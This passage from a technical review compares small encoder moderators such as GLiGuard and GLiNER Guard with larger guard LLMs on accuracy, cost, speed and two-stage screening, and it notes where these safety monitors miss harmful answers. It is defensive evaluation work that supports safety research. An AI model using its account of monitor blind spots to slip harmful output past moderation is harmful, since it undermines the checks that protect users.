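| Ettin 150M | agreed only | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.978 |
| Ettin 400M | all | 0.984 | 0.750 | 0.993 |
| Ettin 400M | agreed only | 0.904 | 0.896 | 0.984 |

Both encoders trained on all the labels are clearly conservative on this subset, although neither was on the full test. Removing the contested answers takes away most opportunities for a false alarm, and all of them for the judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. Those judges have a precision of 1.000 by construction, because an answer counts as harmless only if no judge flagged it. Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 0.33 on the subset, but its perfect precision is not evidence of how it would treat contested answers.

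Jeon and colleagues conclude from the higher scores on the subset that noisy labels limit the encoders more than the encoders' design does. But the subset is also easier, since judges tend to agree on obvious cases. Training on agreed labels raised F1 by about 5 points for both encoders but lowered AUROC by about 0.01. The encoders flagged more answers without getting better at ranking them. Lowering the threshold on the encoders trained with all the labels might have given the same gain in F1.

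### Encoders that read the names of the labels

An ordinary encoder has a fixed set of outputs. GLiGuard, the DeBERTa-based moderator that reads the label names along with the text, lets a developer choose which checks to run on each request. In one pass, it can judge whether a prompt or an answer is safe, detect 14 kinds of harm and 11 kinds of attempt to get around a chatbot's rules, and identify whether the chatbot refused.

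Zaratiana and colleagues compared GLiGuard with six much larger guard models. GLiGuard averaged an F1 of 0.877 on five sets of prompts, where the best guard model reached 0.894. On four sets of answers it averaged 0.827, second to Qwen3Guard's 0.841. The gaps were larger on some individual datasets. GLiGuard led Qwen3Guard by 14 points on answers from SafeRLHF, but trailed WildGuard by 20 points on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

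GLiGuard labels a text unsafe if either its main safety check or its check for kinds of harm finds a problem. The second check can only add flags. It raised F1 from 0.934 to 0.977 on a set of plainly harmful prompts but lowered it from 0.730 to 0.690 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Zaratiana and colleagues chose this rule because it scored best on average on the benchmarks they also used for the final comparison, so the 0.7-point gain on prompts is probably slightly overstated.

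*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a separate family of encoders with a similar design that also find personal data such as names and addresses. The table compares two of them with larger guard models, using F1 for the unsafe class.

| Model | Parameters | English prompts (Aegis 2.0) | Multilingual prompts (PolyGuard) | Multilingual answers (PolyGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
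| GLiNER Guard, compact | 145M | 0.802 | 0.695 | 0.499 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 209M | 0.798 | 0.717 | 0.589 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 0.715 | 0.624 | 0.547 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 0.815 | 0.747 | 0.661 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8B | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.792 |

On English prompts the encoders are close to WildGuard, but on multilingual answers XGuard leads Omni by 20 points and the compact version by 29. One likely reason is that the encoders were trained on at most 384 tokens at a time, and answers are often longer than prompts. Another is that most of the publicly available safety data used to train them was in English or Russian. Omni beats Llama Guard 4, the largest model in the table, in all three columns, so size alone doesn't explain the larger guards' advantage.

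### Changing the policy

If a service starts to allow a kind of text it used to ban, developers of an ordinary encoder need new labels and another training run, while users of a prompted LLM can edit the instructions.

An encoder that reads label names may not offer the same flexibility, because it may not accurately apply labels it wasn't trained on. Minko and colleagues tested this with Banking77, a dataset of requests to a bank in 77 categories. The two compact encoders got 1% and 8% right, and guessing would get about 1%. Omni got 59%, compared with 70% for the general-purpose encoder it was built from. These labels are unrelated to safety, so the encoders might do better on a new kind of harm. Zaratiana and colleagues left tests of other moderation policies to future work.

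Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, an LLM with 9 billion parameters, to apply written policies using a method they call contradictory example training. For each kind of harm, they wrote five policies ranging from permissive to strict, plus smaller variations of some. The same text could therefore be a violation in one training example and acceptable in another. A model that ignored the policy and memorised which texts look harmful would get many of these examples wrong.

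They compared CoPE with prompted models on policies and texts kept out of its training. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Kind of harm | CoPE 9B | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.96 |
| Hate speech, outside dataset (ETHOS) | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.92 |
| Toxicity | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.64 / 0.89 | 0.33 / 0.96 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.72 | 0.48 / 0.95 |
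| Self-harm | 0.83 / 0.93 | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.56 / 0.96 |
| Harassment | 0.69 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.87 |

GPT-4o flagged too little in four of the six tests, so encoders are not the only classifiers with this problem. It flagged too much in the other two, with a precision of 64% for toxicity and 84% for self-harm. Chakrabarti and colleagues summarise its precision as 91% to 100%, which leaves out those two results, and its recall as 17% to 93%. Llama 3.1 8B flagged too much in all six tests.

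CoPE has the best F1 or ties for it in every test. Part of its lead may come from the labels, because for most kinds of harm, its training and test labels came from the same GPT-4-based process, with human corrections. On ETHOS, which other researchers labelled, CoPE and GPT-4o tie at 0.84.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer LLMs don't all make the same errors. In Hakimi and colleagues' study of German comments, GPT-5.2 labelled far too many comments as hostile when it gave a single overall judgement. The newest LLM used by any judge in Jeon and colleagues' comparison is Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. More capable models have come out since, so these results may understate what a prompted LLM can now do.

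### Speed and cost

Jeon and colleagues timed their encoders and Llama Guard 4 on an eight-GPU machine that rents for $22.03 an hour. The table shows results for batches of eight conversations, with costs calculated from the rent and throughput.

| | Ettin 150M | Ettin 400M | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per second | 245 | 101 | 1.3 |
| Median time | 3.6 ms | 9.4 ms | 718 ms |
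| Cost per million conversations | $25 | $60 | $4,700 |

The 150M encoder is 187 times as fast as Llama Guard 4, but the gap isn't always this wide. Llama Guard 4 processed barely more conversations per second in batches than one at a time, which suggests that better serving software could speed it up. On a newer GPU, Minko and colleagues measured 20 milliseconds per request for a compact encoder, 51 for YuFeng-XGuard and 744 for WildGuard, although the two guard models are about the same size.

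An LLM's speed can depend more on how many tokens it writes than on its size. In Zaratiana and colleagues' tests on short texts, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds and Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, took 426. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, took only 85 because it answers with just "yes" or "no".

### Screening with an encoder first

A two-stage system tries to combine the encoder's speed with the larger model's accuracy. In the simplest design, the encoder reads everything and passes on only the texts it flags, and the larger model makes the final decision on those. The overall recall is then

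recall = share of positives passed on × larger model's recall on them

If Jeon and colleagues' 400M encoder screened their held-out answers, it would pass only 13.4% of them to the larger model. But the encoder misses 14.6% of the harmful answers, so overall recall could not exceed 0.854 even if the second model were perfect. If the second model caught 90% of the harmful answers it received, overall recall would be 0.77. With the 150M encoder, recall could not exceed 0.578. That encoder has the higher F1 but would be the worse first stage, because the second model can correct false alarms but not harmful answers that the encoder has already missed. The screening threshold should therefore be low, even if that lowers the encoder's precision.

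In another design, the encoder decides whether to flag a text when it is confident either way, and sends only uncertain cases to a larger model. Minko and colleagues tested this on PolyGuard, with a 147M-parameter encoder and XGuard as the larger model. The encoder made the decision itself if its confidence reached 0.95 in one version and 0.99 in another.

| System | Prompts sent to XGuard | F1, prompts | Answers sent to XGuard | F1, answers |
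|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0% | 0.662 | 0% | 0.491 |
| Two stages, confidence 0.95 | 43% | 0.774 | 35% | 0.650 |
| Two stages, confidence 0.99 | 62% | 0.811 | 58% | 0.702 |
| XGuard alone | 100% | 0.858 | 100% | 0.792 |

Sending 43% of the prompts to XGuard closed 57% of the gap in F1. Sending a random 43% would have closed roughly 43% of it, so the encoder's confidence was only modestly useful for finding its errors. Even when XGuard handled every prompt on which the encoder's confidence was below 0.99, F1 stayed 9 points below that of XGuard alone. The encoder must have made many of its errors with high confidence, so those prompts never reached XGuard for correction.

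The saving depends on how slow the larger model is:

average time = encoder time + share sent on × larger model's time

If the encoder checks every prompt and sends 43% on to XGuard, the average time per prompt is 42 milliseconds, based on single-request times, compared with 51 for XGuard alone. Sending on 62% takes 52 milliseconds, so it saves no time. If the second model were as slow as WildGuard, sending on 62% would still cut the average from 744 to 481 milliseconds. The share sent on would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, because most texts are plainly harmless.

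To find out what the first-stage encoder misses, a service has to check a random sample of the texts it lets through. In the example with the 400M encoder, about 8 of every 1,000 answers it let through would be harmful.
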